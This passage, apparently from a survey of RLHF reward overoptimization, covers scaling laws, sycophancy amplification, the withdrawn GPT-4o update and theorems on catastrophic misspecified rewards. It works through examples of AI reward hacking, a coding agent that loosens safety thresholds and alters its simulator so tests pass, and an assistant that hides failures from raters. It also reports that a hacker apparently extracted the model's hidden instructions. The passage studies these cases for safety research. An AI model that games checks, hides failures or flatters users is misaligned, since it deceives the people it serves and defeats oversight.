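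These results concern only estimation error, because the experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth and cannot detect faults in them. If InstructGPT's reward model had learned to favour needless hedging, the experiment would have counted more hedging as an improvement. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, because the gap between what labels reward and what people intend is a further source of overoptimization that their design leaves out. They also warn that the small reward models may resemble the gold model more closely than any reward model resembles people.

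### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K the largest KL divergence from the base policy that developers allow. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain over the base policy is at most

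$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also describe a way of collecting comparisons that comes within a constant factor of this limit.

The formula comes from choosing the best of n random draws from a bell curve. The best draw lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average, and choosing it moves a policy by a KL divergence, K, of about log n. Limiting K therefore limits how many answers the system can effectively choose among. The data also impose a limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The system has no information about the rest, so it can't knowingly do better than the best relevant answer among those 2M.

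The lower of the two limits determines the gain. With 300,000 comparisons, the data limit corresponds to a K of about 13 if p = 1, and about 6.4 if only one answer in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt. Optimizing beyond that point can't increase the possible gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data raises the limit very slowly, because the square root of log M grows by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. Doubling its value at 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons.

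To test the law, Aouad and colleagues had a gold model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these labels. For each reward model, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the level of optimization at which the gold score peaked. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that level, and about 95% or 96% when they added Bradley-Terry noise that reversed a third of the labels.

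These results are stronger evidence against faster growth than for the exact formula. For the smallest reward model with noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and M explained 57%. With noisy labels, log M fit the results for that model slightly better than its square root did. For the two larger reward models with noise-free labels, the square root fit significantly better. The tests selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model on the scores, so they are weaker evidence about full RLHF.

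In their proof, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal reward model that scores each answer by its expected gold reward, given the comparisons. A policy's expected gold reward then equals its expected score, so raising the score never lowers the gold reward on average. If a learner accounted properly for its uncertainty, the gold reward would therefore plateau, and estimation error alone would not make it fall. Reward models in practice don't account for uncertainty this well, which is probably why the gold reward fell in the experiments.

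This protection depends on a correct model of how the labels arise. If raters are biased towards confident answers and the learner's human model omits that bias, the learner's expected rewards will be wrong, and raising them can lower true value. The labels in this study again come from a gold model, and the added noise has no consistent direction, so the study also measures estimation error. The law implies that developers can allow more optimization as data accumulates. If raters were biased, a developer who did this would optimize harder for a reward that was still just as biased.

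### From a lean in the labels to a lean in behaviour

Sycophancy is the tendency of a system to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list it with wordiness among the surface traits that optimization exaggerates, and argue that such traits raise the score more easily than better reasoning does. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when optimization increases sycophancy, and their analysis deals directly with human-model error. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to represent any scores, which removes estimation error from the theory.

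Their central theorem covers any behaviour g that an answer might show. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. When a system optimizes a learned reward r under a KL penalty with price τ, the average of g changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\tau}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\;e^{r/\tau}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{r/\tau}\big]}$$

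Optimization increases sycophancy exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing answers sampled from the base policy have a larger average weight e^(r/τ) than correcting ones. A similar result holds for best-of-n sampling, with a power of the answer's rank replacing the exponential weight.

Optimization can turn a mild bias in raters' preferences into almost uniform sycophancy. Suppose that 62% of the time, raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it. As in the medical example, the learned reward is then half a unit higher for the wrong answer. If the base policy agrees with the mistake 20% of the time, optimization raises this to 29% at τ = 1, 65% at τ = 0.25 and 97% at τ = 0.1.

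Optimization can only amplify a behaviour that the base policy sometimes shows. The change in how often the policy agrees with the user is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the base policy's rate of agreement. A base policy that gives correct answers with high confidence, and so almost never agrees with a given mistake, changes very little unless the optimization pressure is extreme.

Even if raters prefer agreement in most pairs, the reward learned from their labels may not favour it. Shapira and colleagues take all pairs that contain one agreeing and one correcting answer, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If Bradley-Terry describes the raters, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when this number is positive. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth,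 where the correction is excellent, the average is about −0.1 and the learned reward slightly favours correction. If Bradley-Terry doesn't describe the raters exactly, the learned reward still favours agreement as long as the raters' bias towards it is large enough compared with the model's misfit.

The average scores of agreeing and correcting answers determine whether sycophancy rises or falls only when optimization is weak. Under strong optimization, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh all the others. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining 10%, which flatter unusually well, score 2. If the base policy agrees half the time, optimization at τ = 1 lowers this to 38%, and a developer would conclude that training reduces sycophancy. Stronger optimization at τ = 0.2 raises it to 94%. Shapira and colleagues prove that such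 reversals are possible, using an example that runs in the opposite direction.

Their experiments test how the learned reward affects behaviour. They took factual questions and added a user's mistake, either a suggested wrong answer or a challenge to the system's first answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-n sampling made the chosen answers more sycophantic as n grew, and on the rest it made them less so. A version of the language model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its predecessor.

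These reward models therefore favoured the truth on most of the questions. The experiments don't show that biased raters caused the other cases, because a reward model can also favour a false answer when it doesn't know the facts, which would be an estimation error. Shapira and colleagues base their case that raters contribute on their theorem and on an earlier study, which found that people prefer answers that match the user's beliefs even after allowing for truthfulness. They suggest that this happens because agreement can feel kinder and because raters may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, but nobody has tested this prediction.

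They also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. For each prompt, the penalty is τ times the logarithm of the ratio of agreeing answers' average weight to correcting answers' average weight, or zero if correcting answers have the higher average. In the example above, the penalty is exactly half a unit, and it returns the rate of agreement to the base policy's 20%. The corrected policy is the closest one to the ordinary RLHF result that is no more sycophantic than the base policy. The correction remains theoretical. It needs a reliable way to detect agreement and to tell when the user is wrong, and a system optimized against an unreliable detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

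Larger models seem to reduce estimation error more readily than they reduce sycophancy. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, collects findings that larger reward models lead to higher gold scores, and others that larger language models are more sycophantic. Both would be expected if extra capacity helps a model fit the labels without improving the labels. But most of these comparisons cover only two to five sizes of one model family, and larger models might also be more sycophantic because they are better at noticing what a user believes. Canale's pilot, on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, was inconclusive about whether the effort needed to train sycophancy away grows faster or slower than model size.

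### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had reported in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

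The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

If that account is right, the cause is more likely to be human-model error than a shortage of ratings, since there are so many users. The mistake was to treat a thumbs-up as a sign that an answer served the user well, when it may only have pleased them. OpenAI admitted much the same in its earlier statement, which said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. These ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect that arrangement to produce the strongest bias.

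The tests before release repeated the error. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations also looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable numbers. As with InstructGPT, the same sort of people had both trained the system and judged the result.

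OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it hasn't published an experiment that removes only the thumbs-up signal. Other causes may have contributed. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the effect worse. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker claims to have extracted the model's hidden instructions from before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could explain some of the flattery. The case is good evidence that a deployed system can become sycophantic while its user ratings look fine, but weaker evidence about how much of the change came from the reward.

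Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that the company's published guidelines for model behaviour have an entire section against sycophancy. These guidelines did not prevent sycophancy once the reward signals favoured it.

Optimists can point out that people noticed the fault and OpenAI reversed it, just as developers could correct the endless rallies in Pong once they saw them. The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The episode also suggests that people's judgement contained the information needed to fix the problem. Users rewarded flattery in individual answers, but many people disliked it once they saw the pattern.

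This is a fair defence of RLHF as developers practise it, with people watching and an older version to restore, but a weaker defence of the human model, which failed in training and in the tests with users. Correction also depended on the fault being obvious. In the earlier calculation, a bias of 0.1 units instead of 0.5 would raise the rate of agreement from 20% to 27% at τ = 0.25, and few users would notice that over a weekend. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release and will block a launch if testers' impressions are bad, even when the metrics are good. That should catch more faults of this kind, as long as the testers can recognize them.

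## Whether a small error becomes catastrophic under very strong optimization

The failures described so far did limited damage. In Gans's example, even the most heavily optimized system gives an acceptable answer 40% of the time, and OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o within days. Some researchers expect far worse from systems that optimize much harder, but Gao and colleagues' curves don't support that claim by themselves. They show that optimizing a slightly wrong reward eventually stops helping. To conclude that it eventually does grave harm, leaving people much worse off than if nobody had built the system, we need several more premises:

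1. The system can bring about gravely harmful outcomes as well as useless ones.
2. The learned reward ranks one of these above every good outcome within the system's reach.
3. The system is capable enough to find that outcome, and pursues the reward hard enough to choose it.
4. Nobody corrects the reward or stops the system in time.

A system that only summarizes news articles can cause few grave harms, while one that runs a power grid can cause many. Theorists have mostly studied whether a slightly wrong reward would make a harmful outcome score highest.

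### A theorem about fixed objectives

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the most direct argument for grave harm. It studies objectives that score outcomes instead of actions, such as rewarding a system for curing cancer rather than training it to copy a doctor's actions. Rewarding a cure could lead the system to do something that nobody knows how to do.

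In this model, a designer has a true reward r\* for every outcome. Before the system knows anything about its environment, the designer gives it a proxy for that reward, r̂, which could be an RLHF reward model. The system then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

The paper defines catastrophe using two reference values. The first is the value of the best policy that uses no information about the environment or what the designer wants. The paper's example is a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. The robot is useless but harmless, so this value represents the world as it already is. The second is the value that results when a fully capable system maximizes a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. That system would rearrange the world for some arbitrary purpose, and the value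 is close to zero. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two.

Random behaviour is safe in this model because doing anything dramatic takes skill. A coding agent that made random changes to an energy company's software would get almost none of them accepted. A skilled optimizer can choose among outcomes directly, and by assumption most of those outcomes are bad for people.

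Let p be the chance that a capable system could bring about a given outcome, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome has the highest chance. Let v be the value of optimizing an unrelated reward, plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. If the system's performance is at least V†, the proxy must contain this many bits of information about the true reward:

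$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{v}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-v}\right]$$

With V† = 0.5 and v = 0.001, the bracketed expression is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits.

The factor 1/p arises because the designer has to fix the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes are possible. In the simplest case, the system goes down the proxy's ranking and takes the first outcome it can bring about. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the system typically goes through about a million of them. The designer therefore has to fill roughly the top million places with mostly good outcomes, which takes a few bits for each place. Marklund and colleagues estimate that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of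 outcomes.

They also prove a hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the system maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward, minus its KL divergence from the harmless starting policies, so that λ sets the optimization pressure. If some of the starting policies might be better than others, then however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ will make the system more valuable than the starting point. When λ is tiny, the true value changes by about λ times the covariance between proxy value and true value across those policies, so any proxy that covaries positively with true value helps at first. The theorem doesn't show how large the benefit is or how developers could find the right λ.

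### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

The theorem assumes that random behaviour is safe, which seems reasonable for most machines. Its assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent is more doubtful. It implies that learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other, even one that differs by a single character in a log file. The main purpose of a reward model is to generalize from its training data, which would be impossible under this assumption.

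Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups, and a learner that knows the reward of one outcome knows it for the whole group. The same formula holds, but p is now the chance that the system can reach some outcome in a group. They argue that p would still be tiny, assuming the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible.

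The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible. The system can then reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the requirement falls from about 4 million bits to about 6. Real cases are presumably somewhere in between, but the system can probably almost always reach a broad group, such as all the outcomes in which the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt. The theorem therefore shows that specifying a safe objective takes a great deal of information if human values generalize poorly across outcomes, but it doesn't establish whether they do.

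The estimate of terabytes per outcome also looks too high. The formula counts the bits needed to pick out a good outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe it. If one random outcome in a million were good, 20 bits would be enough. Good outcomes may be much rarer than that among all conceivable streams of data, most of which are gibberish. But the model assumes that possible outcomes are just as likely to be good as impossible ones, while real systems start from a world people have already arranged to suit themselves.

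Value learning might meet even a requirement of billions of bits. The rankings used to train InstructGPT's reward model contained at most about 600,000 bits, assuming a full ranking of nine answers for each of the 33,000 prompts. But that reward model began as a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing, which also contains information about what people value. Its 6 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, can hold up to 96 billion bits, though only some of that can concern human values.

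*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, calls a reference value of this kind problematic because it depends on what a capable system with an unrelated goal would achieve. The paper instead compares the value of the world without the agent to the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human wants, such as a Minecraft world in which every block is random. Performance is catastrophic to degree η if the agent destroys at least a share η of the difference between these two values. In the paper's small grid world, the value without an agent is about 7.8 and the unrelated value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5. This scale separates a robot that breaks a vase from one that ruins a city, but it doesn't show that a wrong reward would lead to either.

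### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents an earlier model that doesn't need to treat outcomes as unrelated. In this model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the machine's reward includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the machine can't raise every attribute at once.

One example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the scores on these four, and the sum of the squared scores can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16, and the system's reward counts only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards these two, the total rises to 20, when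 all four scores are 5. It then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement have each reached 7.1 and the other two have dropped to zero.

The final total is only slightly worse than the starting one because, in this calculation, no score can fall below zero. For grave harm, the attributes that the reward omits must be able to fall much further. Suppose there are only two attributes, revenue a and well-being d, subject to the limit

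$$e^{a}+e^{d}\le 2$$

and both start at 0. Raising revenue to 0.6 lowers well-being to −1.7, and raising revenue to 0.69 lowers well-being to −5.1. Revenue can never pass 0.694, but well-being falls without limit as revenue approaches its maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that strong optimization can become catastrophic whichever attributes the reward omits, under two conditions. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state of the world that is either impossible or undesirable, and the omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough. The assumption most open to doubt is that the reward ignores the omitted attributes completely. A reward model trained on human comparisons is more likely to measure everything people care about imprecisely than to measure half of it perfectly and ignore the rest.

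Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study rewards that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. For example, a machine running a restaurant might be rewarded for both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. Some rewards that rise with both are still highest when the machine serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero. Optimizing such a reward always leads to an efficient result, meaning that no attribute could rise without another falling. But Cross and colleagues prove that it can lead to any efficient result, including the one people like least.

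### Small average errors

Other theorems concern rewards that are nearly right overall. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value never lowers the expected true reward. When every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

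Suppose three options have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy gives them 2, 1.1 and 0. A policy that picks the best option 52% of the time and the worst otherwise earns 1.04 on average under both rewards. Switching to always picking the middle option raises the proxy reward to 1.1 but lowers the true reward to 1, so the proxy is hackable. However, the loss is only 0.04, and a system that fully optimized the proxy would choose the best option.

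Hackability therefore doesn't indicate how much harm a proxy does. The most doubtful part of the definition seems to be that it counts any possible switch between two policies, even one that no training process would make. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan call the definition "clearly too restrictive" in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting lower true reward than the reference policy gets. Gans's example meets this definition because the learned reward correlated closely with true quality but still led to the worst answer.

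Optimizing a nearly correct reward can produce the worst possible outcome. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two switches, where people value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last setting makes two trains crash. If a reward has the correct values for the other three settings but gives the crash a value of 1, optimizing it causes the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and a reward that is wrong about only one of them can still give the worst crash the highest value.

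Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for worlds that vary continuously. No matter how rarely the learned reward differs noticeably from the true one, it could still have a thin spike at the point people like least. The proof shows that such rewards exist, but they stress that it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) extends this concern to learned rewards, showing that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Suppose a harmful action makes up a thousandth of the training data, and the learned reward overrates it by one unit. This adds only 0.001 to the average error, but a system that optimizes the reward may take that action every time. The argument's weak point is its assumption that real training data thinly covers the harmful actions a system could reach. The problem shrinks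 if the data covers them well or the system stays close to the behaviour in the data.

A system can also have high regret without causing grave harm. According to Marklund and colleagues, Fluri and colleagues measure regret as a share of the difference between the best and worst possible results. A system that changes nothing can therefore have high regret if the best possible result is much better than the current situation.

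### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The KL penalty is supposed to stop a system from seeking out rare answers that the reward model badly overrates. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether it does depends on how common extreme errors are. Errors are heavy-tailed if very large ones are rare but still much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

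Suppose the reward model's error exceeds x with probability 1/x². One answer in a trillion is then overrated by more than a million units. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises the average reward by at least 1,000, but its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.02. The other 99.9% of its answers are the same as the base policy's, and the overrated ones needn't be any better. If the error followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.2.

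Kwa and colleagues call this failure catastrophic, but they mean that the system obtains enormous reward while being no more useful than the base policy. Their result is evidence that optimization can stop helping. It would be evidence of grave harm only if the overrated answers were themselves dangerous, since a system that does something terrible even once in a thousand times is a serious threat.

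Kwa and colleagues also searched existing reward models for extreme scores and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. For such errors, they prove that relaxing the KL penalty lets the true value rise without limit. This reassuring result can't apply to every light-tailed error, because the errors in Gans's example are bounded, and so have no tail, yet strong optimization still chose the worst answer. The result must also depend on how the errors relate to true value. The worrying result depends on heavy tails appearing in future rewards, which Kwa and colleagues consider plausible because heavy-tailed distributions are common in real applications.

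### Reasons to expect less harm

Learned values may be close enough to human values that little is lost. Grace (2022) raises this possibility in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* as one of the gaps she sees in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's survival. Little is lost if the learned reward is close to the true one for every outcome the system can reach. If no outcome's score is off by more than 0.01, even unlimited optimization loses at most 0.02. The theorems' alarming results come from rewards that are close on average but badly wrong for some outcomes. Cross and colleagues admit that their spiked reward isn't natural, and cite evidence that machine learning favours simple functions.

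But a damaging error can also be simple. A preference for confident answers is easy to learn and affects many answers without requiring a spike. *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) also gives a reason to doubt that closeness in ordinary cases carries over to extreme ones. Religious and rule-based moralities agree that people should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, a religious morality might have everyone singing songs of praise in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, while a rule-based one might require everyone to be a libertarian. Most training data comes from ordinary cases, where these views would be hard to tell apart. But this argument applies equally to any one person's values, so it may be more a reason not to maximize any single set of values than a reason to worry about errors in learning them.

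Another reply is that real systems do not maximize a fixed score without limit. Developers stop training early, penalize distance from the base policy and usually freeze the system's parameters before deploying it. Extreme outcomes can also be hard to find. If the base policy gives a harmful answer once in a trillion times, best-of-n sampling would need about a trillion drafts to have a good chance of including it. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used at most 60,000.

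That protection is weaker for a system that plans, because it can search for steps that raise its score rather than find them by chance. Marklund and colleagues agree that a frozen system isn't explicitly optimizing anything when people use it. But some researchers worry that it may still behave as if it were, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe. They also point out that limiting a system's capabilities limits its benefits, which gives developers a reason to relax the limits.

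People can also revise an objective as errors appear, as they did with Pong and GPT-4o. The theorem about fixed objectives doesn't cover such revision, which Marklund and colleagues suggest as a possible remedy if it is continual. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a system optimizing a repaired reward does no worse than the reference policy.

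Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when revising a machine's reward is guaranteed to help. At regular intervals, people give the machine a new reward covering the attributes for which a small shift of resources would help them most at that moment. Every round then improves the world, as long as the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people step in. If the machine might lower an attribute omitted from the reward for almost no gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. They add that the machine must not hinder people from changing its reward.

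Revision also requires people to notice the error before it does serious damage. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, an energy company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and protective equipment shuts down. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages fall and the tests look fine, so the first clear sign of trouble may be a catastrophic blackout. The company could easily correct this fault if it knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible faults to rule them all out in advance.

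### What would tell the views apart

Experiments on chatbots can't settle whether strong optimization does grave harm, because the worst a chatbot can usually do in them is give a bad answer. A better test would use a simulated world in which disasters are possible and the experimenters know the true reward. They would keep the learned reward fixed, make the system more and more capable, and compare the true reward it achieves with the true reward if it were never deployed. If the true reward levelled off near that baseline, the evidence would favour the view that optimization merely stops helping. If it kept falling further below the baseline as capability grew, the evidence would favour Marklund and colleagues.

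Researchers could also measure the largest error that a thorough search can find in a reward model. If that error shrinks along with the average error as the model gets more data, then "close enough" is a realistic goal. If the average error falls but searches keep finding outcomes that the model overrates just as badly, average accuracy is a poor guide to safety. Kwa and colleagues took a first step by searching for extreme scores, and their result favours the optimists so far.

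If the case for revision is right, then as deployed systems become more capable, people should keep finding serious faults while the damage is still small, and each correction should leave fewer faults to find. The case would be weaker if new faults kept appearing as fast as developers fixed the old ones, or if people learned about faults only from the harm they had caused.

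## When the system knows more than the people who judge it

People sometimes miss a fault even in a simple task. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people judged its attempts from video. Lang and Forré (2025) recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that the raters sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour.

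These raters wanted the right thing and approved of what they believed had happened. The error was in the human model, which treated their ratings as judgments of what had actually happened. A learner that assumes the raters saw everything infers that they like a hand in front of a ball. It would have inferred that they like grasping if it had correctly modeled what they believed.

Raters can be wrong about what happened because part of it is hidden from them, or because they see all of it but don't understand it, as when someone untrained in mathematics reads a proof. Both problems should grow as systems do more work out of sight and on harder subjects.

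### Why hiding a failure can pay

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider an AI assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install a second program, using either a command that reports errors or one that discards them. Suppose the installation works half the time with either command, and that a hidden failure is 1 point worse for the user than a reported one.

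| What happens | True value | What the log shows about the second program | Value in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation works | 11 | a success message | 11 |
| It fails and the assistant reports it | −4 | an error message | −4 |
| It fails and the assistant hides it | −5 | nothing | 0.4 |
| The assistant never tries | 1 | nothing | 0.4 |

The rater can't tell the last two rows apart. If the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant never tried and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, the empty log has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5), or 0.4.

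A hidden failure therefore looks 4.4 points better to the rater than a reported one, although it is 1 point worse. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the rater prefers the hidden failure about 99% of the time, while a rater who saw everything would prefer it 27% of the time. On average, the command that reports errors is worth 3.5 points and looks that good to the rater, while the command that discards them is worth 3 but looks worth 5.7. A system trained on these comparisons learns to use the second command, and it can do so without intending to mislead anyone.

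The agent stops benefiting from hiding failures once the rater is suspicious enough. With these numbers, the rater would have to believe that an empty log conceals a failure more than five times out of six. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents with raters of varying suspicion, and the agents switched commands at the level the theory predicted.

### Too much trust and too much suspicion

More suspicious raters can cause a different failure. In a second example from Lang and colleagues, the assistant has installed Python and may add the NumPy package. A successful installation shows no message unless the assistant asks for a detailed log, which annoys the user. Suppose a success without the log is worth 6, a success with it is worth 5, a visible failure is worth 0, and stopping after Python is worth 1. If half of all attempts succeed, the best choice is to try installing NumPy without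 the log, which is worth 3 on average.

Silence in the log could mean that NumPy is installed or that the assistant never tried to install it. A trusting rater who thinks success is 90% likely values silence at 5.5, so the assistant gets its best rating by skipping the installation, which is really worth 1. A suspicious rater who thinks success is only 10% likely values silence at 1.5, so the assistant does best by producing the detailed log that the user didn't want, for an average of 2.5.

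Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, in which a system looks better because raters overestimate it more. They call the second overjustification, in which a system gives up true value so that raters underestimate it less. They prove that one or both must occur whenever standard RLHF, given unlimited comparisons, prefers a worse policy to the best one. The proof assumes that what raters see is fixed by what happened, with no randomness. The reason is simple arithmetic. If J is a policy's true average value, E⁺ the average amount by which raters overestimate it and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it, then its apparent value is

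$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

If a policy looks better than the best one but is worth less, its E⁺ must be higher or its E⁻ lower.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss. It also assumes that raters weigh the possibilities correctly given their beliefs and that their choices are no worse than Boltzmann noise would make them. Lang and colleagues consider this optimistic, and real raters could do worse.

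### When a model of the rater's beliefs repairs the damage

Suppose the learner knows that the suspicious rater thinks silence means success only 10% of the time. It can infer from the ratings that silence is worth 1.5 and, because rewards add up over steps, from logs with nothing hidden that stopping after Python is worth 1. It then solves 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × V = 1.5 and finds the correct value of a quiet success, 6, even though the rater's beliefs haven't changed.

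This doesn't work for the first example. When the installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the assistant was discarding errors, so ratings reveal only an average of the two cases. If the rater thinks the cases equally likely, an average of 11 could mean that success is worth 11 in both, but it fits equally well with success being worth 21 with errors discarded and 1 with errors reported. A system that learned the second set of values would go on hiding failures. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity, and it can persist even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the rater.

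Lang and colleagues ran four small tests with a simulated rater whose beliefs were available to the learner. Standard RLHF chose the wrong action in all four. The learner that accounted for the rater's beliefs chose correctly in three, although they attributed one of those three to luck because the ratings had not settled which action was right.

### How approximate the model of beliefs may be

Nobody knows a real rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity is zero, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred values. Like the average-case theorem of Hong and colleagues, this result is hopeful, but much depends on the size of the multiplier. In the NumPy example, a learner that assumes 11% when the truth is 10% infers that a quiet success is worth about 5.5 instead of 6. If the rater's true figure is 1% and the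 learner assumes 2%, the same one-percentage-point error gives 3.5, and the learner wrongly prefers the detailed log. Raters who almost never consider a possibility reveal very little about how they value it, so the learner has to know their beliefs very precisely.

Lang and Forré look for a different kind of tolerance. They point out that people don't hold beliefs about every detail of what a system did, and instead describe a rater by the features the rater thinks are present. In one of their examples, raters judge code by its validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security holes. If the raters miss the only security hole in the sample, their ratings contain no information about security holes, and a reward function that rewards the system for creating them fits the data perfectly.

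Adding one program whose hole the raters notice fixes this, provided the learner's model of the raters includes which hole they missed. Suppose valid code is worth 2 and a hole subtracts 5. The raters give 2 to the program whose hole they missed and −3 to the one whose hole they saw, and the learner correctly attributes the difference of 5 to the hole. A learner whose model said the raters had seen both holes would have to fit two different ratings to the same features, and its best fit would subtract 2.5 for a hole, half the true amount.

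Lang and Forré prove that a learner can infer exactly the right values even if its model of the rater differs from the true one, provided the model meets two conditions. It must cover the true model, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can. It must also be complete, meaning that only one set of values for the system's behaviour fits the feedback. A model with far more features than the rater uses can meet both conditions. But a more general model usually leaves more undetermined, so it may need more varied feedback.

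This theorem applies when the model is too general, but not when it is slightly wrong. A covering model must still reproduce the rater's blind spots, and Lang and Forré leave a theory of approximate covering to future work.

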